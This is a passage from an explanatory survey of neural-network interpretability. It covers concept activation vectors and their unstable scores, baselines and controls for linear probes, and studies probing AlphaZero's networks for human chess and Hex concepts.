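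Pahde and colleagues tested this on real networks by making pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp added to a photo of a skin lesion. They used the difference between the paired activations as the true direction. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction, but the classifier's vector was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. They therefore recommend classifiers for detecting a concept and the difference of averages for measuring sensitivity to it.

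They also created ten classes of artificial birds, each defined by one body part, with the other parts chosen at random. A network that recognizes these birds has to use the defining part, so the score should be far from 0.5. It was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested when the vector was the difference of averages, but in only one of them when the vector came from a classifier.

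A closely related method, *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), uses the vector from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. This vector points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups' averages, because the overall average lies on the line between them. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that it matches the standard classifier's vector under strong assumptions, including that both groups are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. The method's main advantage is that it was on average 46 times faster to compute, which matters when a layer has a million activations.

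*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) derives a vector from the border between two concepts. The method finds pairs of neighbouring points on opposite sides of the border, scales the difference within each pair to length 1, and looks for the vector most similar to all these differences. Like the other methods, it assumes that a flat boundary can separate the concepts and that one direction can describe most of the change between them. It also relies heavily on the few points near the border.

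Walker compared the method with classifier-based vectors on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, averaging the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. Moving along a boundary vector towards a digit almost always raised that digit's output more than moving along a classifier-based vector did. But a larger effect doesn't mean that a vector represents a concept more faithfully, because the direction with the largest effect on an output is that output's gradient, whatever the direction represents. The concepts were also the network's own output classes, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a concept like "striped".

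### Unstable scores

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the results depend on the random comparison examples. They proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, tables and text, including with a small language model. The variance of each input's sensitivity also falls in proportion to 1/N. In most of their experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew.

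This happens because the score counts the signs of the sensitivity estimates. If an input's true sensitivity is zero, its estimate is positive or negative by chance. A more precise vector brings the estimate closer to zero, but its sign is still random. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random images among many runs and averaging the scores. To get a stable vector, they recommend using the difference of averages with as many images as possible.

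Schnoor and colleagues instead replace the sign count. They divide each sensitivity S by τ, its standard deviation across different samples of images, and use the cumulative normal distribution Φ to convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. Under their assumptions, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.4 for all four zebra photos in the table, their values are 0.69, 0.84, 0.69 and 0.00, which average to a score of 0.56, compared with 0.75 from counting signs.

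They argue that researchers should then use all their images to fit a single vector. With a different scaling, their score has the same average as that of the many-run method and no more variance. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice was for scores that count signs, so it conflicts with this less than it seems to. Neither approach measures the size of the effect. With enough images, τ becomes so small that even a negligible positive sensitivity contributes almost 1.

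### What has followed TCAV

Researchers still use TCAV and its vectors, mostly on image classifiers. *Probing the Probes* (2025) computed scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 classes of a standard classifier. The scores were clearly positive for the dog breeds and mostly near 0.5 for other classes, but they depended heavily on the layer. Wenkmann and Garreau list other known problems, including vectors that mix related concepts or change with the concept's position in the image.

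Concept vectors can also help find and remove shortcuts, where a network relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses them to measure a classifier's sensitivity to such an attribute. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks with a penalty on the square of this sensitivity. In one network that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, the timestamp area accounted for 62% of the pixels' estimated relevance to the output before retraining. Retraining reduced this to 55% when the concept vector came from a standard classifier and to 26% when it was the difference of averages. This is good practical evidence that the choice of vector matters.

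Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, object that sensitivity doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient for an output. They obtain concept vectors from written descriptions, using CLIP to connect words and images, and then erase different combinations of concepts from the activations. They search separately for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the network's answer when all the other listed concepts are erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer.

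The network still classified some photos of ships correctly after every concept except "harbour" was erased. That suggests it can recognize a ship from its surroundings, which a positive sensitivity to "harbour" would not have shown. The conclusion depends on how cleanly the method erases the other concepts, and Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter the strength of others.

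## Baselines: what a probe score must be compared with

A concept direction usually comes from a probe, so it is only as trustworthy as the probe's score. Even if the probe scores high on held-out inputs, it may have learned the concept by itself, which would violate premise 2, or it may be relying on surface features of the input, which would violate premise 3. Researchers test these possibilities by measuring what the probe would score if they were true.

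### Why fitting the training data proves nothing

A linear probe on 16,384 activations can fit any labels on 16,385 positions (see the first section) because it has enough adjustable numbers. For example, a linear probe on two activations has three: the weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b. Requiring a reading of +1 for each "yes" and −1 for each "no" gives one equation per position. With three positions, the equations always have a solution unless the three points lie on a line.

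Take positions A (3, 1), D (1, 2) and F (3, 3) from the worked example. The queen can be captured only in A, but suppose coin flips label D "yes" and the other two "no". The equations are

3w₁ + w₂ + b = −1 (position A)

w₁ + 2w₂ + b = +1 (position D)

3w₁ + 3w₂ + b = −1 (position F)

and their solution is w₁ = −1, w₂ = 0, b = 2. The probe 2 − h₁ fits the labels perfectly, although they have nothing to do with chess.

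A probe on d activations has d + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can fit any labels on d + 1 points in general position (with no special alignment, such as three on a line). With one more point, it can fit most labellings but not all. For example, a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points in a plane. At 2(d + 1) points, the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. A probe on 16,384 activations therefore has an even chance of fitting labels assigned by coin flip at 32,770 positions.

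Testing a probe on held-out inputs shows whether it has only fitted random labels. This test is less useful when training and test inputs share parts, as sentences share words. A probe that has memorized that "table" is a noun will usually label "table" correctly in a new sentence too.

### A network cannot add information to its input

One might hope to avoid these problems by measuring how much information about the concept the activations contain. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the answer is known in advance. They define the information that activations R carry about a label T as

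I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The network computes R from the sentence alone, so R cannot carry more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from R, so R cannot carry less either. The two amounts are equal, even if the network has learned nothing.

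Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex, because every probe underestimates the information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe extracting grammar from the activations and a probe learning grammar. The argument is valid, but it implies that I(T; R) is the wrong thing to measure if we want to learn about the network.

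Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why. They compared BERT, an early language model from Google, with fastText, which assigns each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. But in Basque, the remaining uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.29 bits with fastText, because a probe with limited training data couldn't extract everything from BERT. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. They suggest that future work should focus on how easy the information is to extract.

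*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) counts only the information that a chosen family of probes can extract. By this measure, a network's processing can create usable information, as decrypting a document does. The choice of probe is therefore part of the claim, and "a linear probe can read this" is a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the concept.

### Random labels

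Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They kept the sentences and the set of 45 part-of-speech tags, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to identify each word from the activations and memorize its tag. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

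They tested linear probes and probes with a hidden layer, which are themselves small neural networks, on the first layer of the language model ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags, but it could memorize nearly all the random ones. Limiting it to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, a popular remedy that switches off random parts of the probe during training, did not help.

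Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real tags, not that it did. High selectivity makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but Barez and colleagues go too far when they conclude from it that the activations genuinely encode the property. Suppose a layer contained only the last two letters of each word. A linear probe could learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs, but it would do badly on random tags, which are unrelated to spelling. Its selectivity would be high even though the network had computed no grammar. High selectivity is therefore evidence for premise 2 but not for premise 3.

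Selectivity also depends on the layer. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which would make the random tags harder to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model, which scored 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe and not on the activations. This objection seems right, because the activations determine how easily a probe can identify the word.

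Control labels can be designed for other shortcuts too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning, when copied elsewhere, let the model recover the answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. This control also supports premise 3, but only for position.

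### Untrained networks

Another control is to run the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. If the score stays the same, the network's training doesn't explain it. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tried this with networks that read sentences word by word. When the probe was given all the training data, the untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below the best trained one on parts of speech, and 8 points below on a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags.

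An untrained network has not learned grammar, but its activations still reflect which words are in the sentence, and a probe with enough examples can memorize the tags that go with particular combinations of words. Two of Zhang and Bowman's results support this explanation. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the untrained network scored below every trained one, and even below the rule of giving each word its most common tag. They also trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat all the trained ones on this task.

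Comparing accuracies can understate what training has done. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. The probe on the untrained network may have relied more on word identity to reach almost the same accuracy.

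### Description length

Zhang and Bowman separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe less data, while Hewitt and Liang made probes more selective by making them smaller. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for both the amount of data and the size of the probe in a single measure. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits for p = 0.95.

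Bob also needs the probe. In one version of the method, Alice includes its weights in the message, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. In the other, called online coding, she sends the labels in batches, and after each batch she and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.

Suppose there are eight yes-or-no labels. The first two take 1 bit each to encode because there is no trained probe yet. If a probe trained on those two gives each of the next two correct labels a probability of 0.8, they take 0.32 bits each. If retraining on all four raises the probability to 0.95 for the last four, they take 0.07 bits each. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. With a probe that needed all eight examples before it could predict anything, the labels would still take 8 bits.

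Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo's input layer, where each word has a fixed vector. A large probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy alone, ELMo would seem to represent the random tags better. But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. After the method removed unneeded units, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

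The measure also distinguished trained from untrained networks on most tasks. One exception was deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On ELMo's second layer, the version that counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the untrained one, while online coding gave 55 and 65. The two versions therefore don't always agree. Hewitt and colleagues point out that researchers still have to choose a type of probe.

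### Conditional probing

Even a simple probe on a trained network may rely on surface features. A common check is to train a second probe on those features alone and subtract its score from the first probe's. Hewitt and colleagues show that this subtraction can hide what a layer contributes.

Suppose 90 out of 100 words have their usual part of speech, so a probe that receives only the word gets 90 right. A layer encodes the correct tags for the ten exceptions and nothing about the other words. A probe on this layer gets the exceptions right but has to guess the rest, and scores perhaps 40. Subtracting the word-only score gives −50, which wrongly suggests that the layer is useless. A probe that receives both the word and the layer's activations can get all 100 right, 10 more than the word-only probe.

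Conditional probing measures what the activations add to the surface features. One probe receives both, and the other receives the surface features with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their scores is the activations' contribution.

Hewitt and colleagues used word vectors from the input layer as the surface features. With plain subtraction, ELMo's first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the input layer, and the second had 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent decline between the layers came from losing information that was already in the input layer. They found a similar pattern in RoBERTa, but conditioning did not change the trends for sentiment or named entities.

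### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Surface features can predict more than one might expect. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed the language model OLMo-2 1B for moral content, using pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probe accuracy reached about 95% after 4,000 training steps and barely changed over the next 32,000, but a single loaded word is enough to tell the sentences in such a pair apart.

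Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs in which the moral judgment depends on milder words, such as lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. A classifier that used only individual words still scored 63%, so probes should be compared with that score rather than 50%. The probes also worked on types of sentence left out of their training, which is better evidence than the original 95% because those sentences shared almost none of the words that give away the answer.

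Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from a declared set of simple features, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom. The normalized score is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

which is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. In these invented examples, the probe's R² is always 0.6.

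| Concept | Simple features | Floor | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility of White's pieces | Number of pieces | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Mobility of White's pieces | Number and type of pieces | 0.65 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| A patient's average blood pressure | Age | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

A chess position fully determines mobility, so the ceiling for mobility is 1. The third network sees the patient's age and a few noisy readings, which aren't enough to predict the average perfectly, so the ceiling there is below 1. The probe in the second row scores below the floor, which can happen when a layer has discarded some of the simple features. The layer might still contain information that those features lack, so U can understate its contribution. Garg also describes a version that avoids this problem by dividing the gain from conditional probing by the headroom.

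Garg applied the method to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The raw scores on two datasets were 0.81 and 0.57, and the floors were 0.60 and 0.13. The probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second, so the two results were much closer by this measure than by raw score.

### The meta-analysis experiment

The clearest test of the method is an artificial task in which Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly. Small networks learned to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Each input consisted of 32 simulated studies, with an estimated effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ² for each. The true effects also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never saw. If τ² were known, the best weight for each study would be

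wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²).

If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 0.4 and τ² is 0, their weights are 10 and 2.5, so the more precise study counts four times as much. If τ² is 0.5, the weights are about 1.67 and 1.11, and the more precise study counts only 1.5 times as much. The network must estimate τ² from the spread of the studies' results to weight them well.

The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of the weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimated effects. Garg then changed the data so that most of the uncertainty came from sampling variance rather than variation between studies. These are the results for the largest network.

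| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The share of headroom recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is within the variation between training runs. It therefore gives no sign that the network's representation broke down, even though the network's prediction error rose twelvefold. The raw score fell sharply, but the ceiling fell too. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

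This result shows what a probe can recover, but not how well the network uses that information. On the original data, the network's error was 3% higher than that of an ideal estimator that was given τ², and on the shifted data it was about twice as high. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the network isn't given τ², but the network may also have used the information it had less effectively.

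### How headroom vanishes

Headroom can vanish in two ways. One is that the target stops depending on the hidden variable, so the floor rises to meet the ceiling. For a study with a sampling variance of 10, changing τ² from 0 to 0.5 only changes the weight from 0.100 to 0.095. The sampling variance alone then gives almost the whole answer. More generally, if changing the hidden variable Z by one unit changes the target T by at most L, then

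headroom ≤ L² × Var(Z) / Var(T).

The other is that the input stops revealing the hidden variable, so the ceiling falls to meet the floor. The target may still depend strongly on τ², but the studies are too noisy for anyone to infer it. If Z can change the target by at most M in total, and the evidence beyond the simple features carries I units of information about Z (measured with natural logarithms), then

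headroom ≤ M² × I / (2 × Var(T)).

In the meta-analysis experiment, the ceiling fell by about 0.36 while the floor rose by only 0.08, so the headroom shrank mainly because the input contained less information about τ². Garg also varied the two causes separately in simulated gene data and found large headroom only when the target depended on the hidden variable and the data contained information about that variable.

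When there is no headroom, a probe cannot show that a network has computed anything beyond the simple features. When there is very little headroom, U becomes unstable. With a floor of 0.96 and a ceiling of 1, a probe scoring 0.97 has a U of 0.25, while one scoring 0.95 has a U of −0.25. Garg then compares the raw scores with the floor instead.

### The choice of floor

A probe's result can depend on which floor the researcher declares. A floor based on almost nothing makes the probe look impressive, while one based on the full input leaves no room for the probe to improve on it. For a network that plays Othello, Garg's floor rose from 0.62 to 0.80 as the list of simple features grew. The choice mattered less for a network trained on molecules, where four increasingly detailed floors changed the share recovered for one electron energy only from 0.71 to 0.69.

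Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several floors when there is no obvious choice. This makes it harder, but not impossible, to pick a convenient floor. For published probes on language models, Garg computes the floor from the words and letters of the input text, which in principle contain as much information as the text. This floor is limited by how much a simple model can learn from them with the probe's training data, so a better model could raise it. Because the true ceiling is unknown in these cases, Garg sets it to 1, which can make U too low.

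A floor also covers only the features on its list, so a probe can score well above it by detecting an unlisted feature that accompanies the concept. For example, a probe meant to detect a threat to the queen might instead detect a losing position.

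## Chess: which human concepts AlphaZero's network encodes

McGrath and colleagues used AlphaZero to test whether human concepts appear in a network that nobody trained to imitate people. They chose it because it learned only from games against itself and plays better than any person. If a language model or an image classifier represents human concepts, it may have absorbed them from text that people wrote or labels that people chose, but AlphaZero had no such training data.

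AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result of the game. The search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

### The concepts and the positions

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written formula for evaluating positions. The formula adds up terms for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and so on. Most terms come in separate versions for White, Black and the difference between them, and for different phases of the game. This gave 93 concepts, including the total score. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. Most of these are more specific, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable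 pieces at once, whether the opponent threatens mate in one move, or whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

The positions came from 100,000 human games, which served only to test the finished network and its earlier versions. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions had the concept. Every version received the same positions, so any difference in their scores must come from the networks.

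### A sparse probe

The 16,384 activations in each layer of the network's main body consist of 256 for each of the 64 squares. An ordinary linear probe on so many activations can easily overfit, so McGrath and colleagues used a sparse one, which relies on only a small share of them. For a numerical concept, they chose the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/N) Σₙ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |wᵢ| + |b|),

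where zₙ is the list of activations for position n and cₙ is the concept's value there. The first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The penalty makes most weights exactly zero. Suppose an activation equals 1 in a share p of the positions, all of which have the concept, and 0 everywhere else. If we ignore the constant and the other activations, a weight of w reduces the average squared error by p(2w − w²) and adds a penalty of λw. The best weight is then 1 − λ/(2p), or zero if p is below λ/2. With λ = 0.01, an activation that equals 1 in 5% of positions gets a weight of 0.9, while one that equals 1 in 0.4% of positions gets a weight of zero.

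The score for numerical concepts is r², which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy, rescaled so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1.

### How good were the controls?

McGrath and colleagues used two controls. In one, they trained the same kind of probe on the network's input, which mostly records which piece stands on which square. In the other, they replaced the concept with a random number for each position. In the 2022 version, they also used the untrained network as a baseline. For many concepts, scores were low on both the input and the untrained network. Scores for the random numbers were zero everywhere.

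The random numbers are a weaker control than they seem, because no probe, however powerful, could have predicted them. Each position had its own number and no test position appeared in the training set, so a probe could not memorize numbers and reuse them, as it could with Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The untrained network better supports premise 2, because a probe that could compute the concepts by itself should have had some success with that network too.

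A different problem with the input control is that a low score on the input doesn't always mean the concept takes more than a weighted sum to compute. The concept may just need more weights than the sparse probe's penalty allows. For example, the simplest measure of material counts 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The difference between the two sides is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could read it perfectly. Yet the sparse probe could predict this difference only after the network was trained, and it did better in deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the trained network stores the difference compactly. The problem is less serious for a concept like a mate threat, which depends on how the pieces interact and can't be captured exactly by a weighted sum of piece positions.

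### What, when and where

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer of many versions of the network, saved over its million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores against layer and training step in what they called a what-when-where plot.

| Concept | Score across the layers of the trained network |
|---|---|
| One side's material, by simple count | High everywhere, including the input |
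| Stockfish's total score | Above 0.75 after ten layers |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | Rises throughout |
| Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance | Peaks early, then falls |
| Own pawns on the colour of one's only bishop | Low even at its peak |

Early in training, Stockfish's total score was almost impossible to predict from AlphaZero's network. Prediction accuracy began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. For many other concepts, accuracy began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second AlphaZero, trained from a different random starting point, produced matching plots.

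Scores for checks, queen captures and threats rose over the first several layers, partly because each step of the network's computation combines only neighbouring squares. Connecting a bishop with a piece at the far end of its diagonal therefore takes several layers. The researchers also looked for recurring patterns in the activations without using concept labels. One pattern in the first layer marked diagonal moves of at most three squares, and another in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. These patterns are useful supporting evidence because they were found without a probe that could have imposed the concept, but people still had to interpret them, and most patterns in later layers remain unexplained.

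Detecting a mate threat requires considering what the opponent could do next, so the rising score suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search program.

The concepts that fade are harder to interpret. One is imbalance, Stockfish's score for combinations of pieces, such as a bishop pair against a bishop and a knight. Later layers may have used this information and then discarded it, or kept it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, a researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it.

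Most of the concepts the probes failed to recover are about pawns. This could be a limitation of the network, but there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a pawn concept may depend on many activations and be harder to recover under the penalty.

### The probe's largest errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. They used layer 10 of the fully trained network and took the worst 0.05%, or about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

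The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take back. Stockfish's formula evaluates the board as it stands, with White a queen down. This does no harm in play, because Stockfish's search follows the exchange to its end before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network's evaluation needs to account for the recapture.

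If this explanation is right, the network's evaluation was more accurate than the label, and this difference lowered the probe's score. The researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the positions, but they had not searched for a convenient example. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. Positions where a queen is about to be captured are also uncommon, so 12 out of 12 is very unlikely to be chance.

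### The researchers' own doubts

McGrath and colleagues say that no value of r² between 0 and 1 separates concepts that are present in the network from concepts that are absent. They find a sharp rise in r² from one layer or training step to the next more convincing than any particular value, but describe this as an intuition.

The sparsity penalty can also make the probe miss a concept that is spread over the board. They imagine 64 activations, one per square, each of which is positive only when the opponent's queen stands on that square and can be taken. Together, these activations show whether the queen can be taken anywhere on the board. But if it can be taken on d8 in 5% of positions and on a8 in 0.4%, the simplified formula above gives the d8 activation a weight of 0.9 and the a8 activation a weight of zero. The probe then misses every possible capture on a8, although the network detects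 them all.

Premise 4 is open to more serious doubt, because the probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept. Testing on held-out positions doesn't rule this out, since whatever accompanies the concept in the training positions usually accompanies it in the test positions too.

To separate correlated concepts, researchers usually change one, keep everything else the same and see what happens. "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses a pinned queen to show why this can be impossible in chess. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e4, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between them are empty. The rook can take the queen. Moving the queen to d4 makes it safe but puts White in check, because the rook now attacks the king. Removing the rook avoids the check but changes the material. Adding a pawn on e6 blocks the rook but changes both the material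 and the mobility of the pieces. No other position differs from this one only in whether the queen can be captured, because the rules of chess link that concept to the others.

The alternative is to change the activations that the probe reads instead of changing the board. However, the new activations may be unlike any that a real position produces, and the later layers may then compute nonsense. McGrath and colleagues discuss this intervention but didn't carry it out, so they didn't test premise 5.

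### Indirect evidence of use

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also examines how the concepts relate to the network's expected result, by fitting a formula that predicts this output from the concepts' values without using the activations. When the only concepts were differences in piece counts, after 128,000 training steps the fitted piece values approached the ones beginners learn. When the concepts were six terms from Stockfish's evaluation, material became important first. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000 steps, when probes also began to find many of these concepts. Imbalance ended up with almost no weight, which is consistent with the probe's failure to recover it from the last layer.

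The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing any of these results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of material, while the one at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp. According to McGrath and colleagues, the later version won all 100 games between them. Kramnik thought the main improvement after that was in king safety.

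The agreement between the probes, the formula and Kramnik makes it more plausible that the network uses something like these concepts. But the network improved in many ways between 16,000 and 64,000 training steps, and none of this evidence isolates the effect of the directions that the probes found.

### Hex: probes and behavioural tests

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied versions of AlphaZero that play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with a chain of pieces. The concepts were nine patterns that Hex players learn. In the simplest, the bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe.

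For each pattern, the researchers generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they shuffled the cells of the boards in a consistent way and trained new probes on the network's activations for the shuffled boards. These boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. This is a better control than the random numbers in the chess study, because a probe that could learn the patterns by itself could succeed on it. Most patterns passed this control. Two patterns along the edges did less well, because probes could easily detect them even on shuffled boards.

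Lovering and colleagues then tested whether AlphaZero could act on the patterns, using 100 boards for each. In the tests of the seven patterns that help a player connect, the opponent attacks the pattern, and AlphaZero loses unless it answers correctly. By the end of training, it could win with all seven. The other two patterns contain cells that are pointless to fill, and AlphaZero still filled such cells in about a quarter of the tests.

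Neither result is conclusive. AlphaZero earns the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one, so it may waste a move even if its network detects that the move is pointless. Lovering and colleagues point out that a player that simply blocked any chain about to win could pass all the tests for the seven useful patterns. They also note that they did not test whether an error in representing a pattern causes an error in play.

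More surprisingly, AlphaZero's play on the tests began to improve before the probes did. The researchers suggest that the search program finds a pattern first and the network learns it later, because the network is trained to predict the moves that the search selects. A what-when-where plot can therefore show a concept appearing later than it did in AlphaZero as a whole. They also found that a pattern was easiest to read in the last layers when it decided the game immediately, and in the middle layers when it mattered only later in the game.

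### Concepts that people lacked

All these studies begin with a human concept and look for it in the network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't.

Since nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, the researchers used AlphaZero's search instead of labels. In a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. They looked for a sparse vector whose dot product with the activations is higher along the preferred line than along the inferior ones, move by move. They treated such a vector as a candidate for the concept behind the preferred line.

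They then filtered the candidates for teachability. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fit a candidate vector, and checked whether it then agreed more often with the final version on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Next, they kept only the vectors that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

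Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated it to e3. The weakness later allowed White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

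This is good evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero's moves, but weaker evidence that each vector represents a single concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped to settle this. The experiment with the weaker version of AlphaZero included such a comparison, and training on a concept's positions worked better than training on random ones. But training on the concept's positions also led to more improvement on random positions, so some of the benefit was not specific to the concept. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that it is not obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

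### Later chess networks

More recent studies mostly use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

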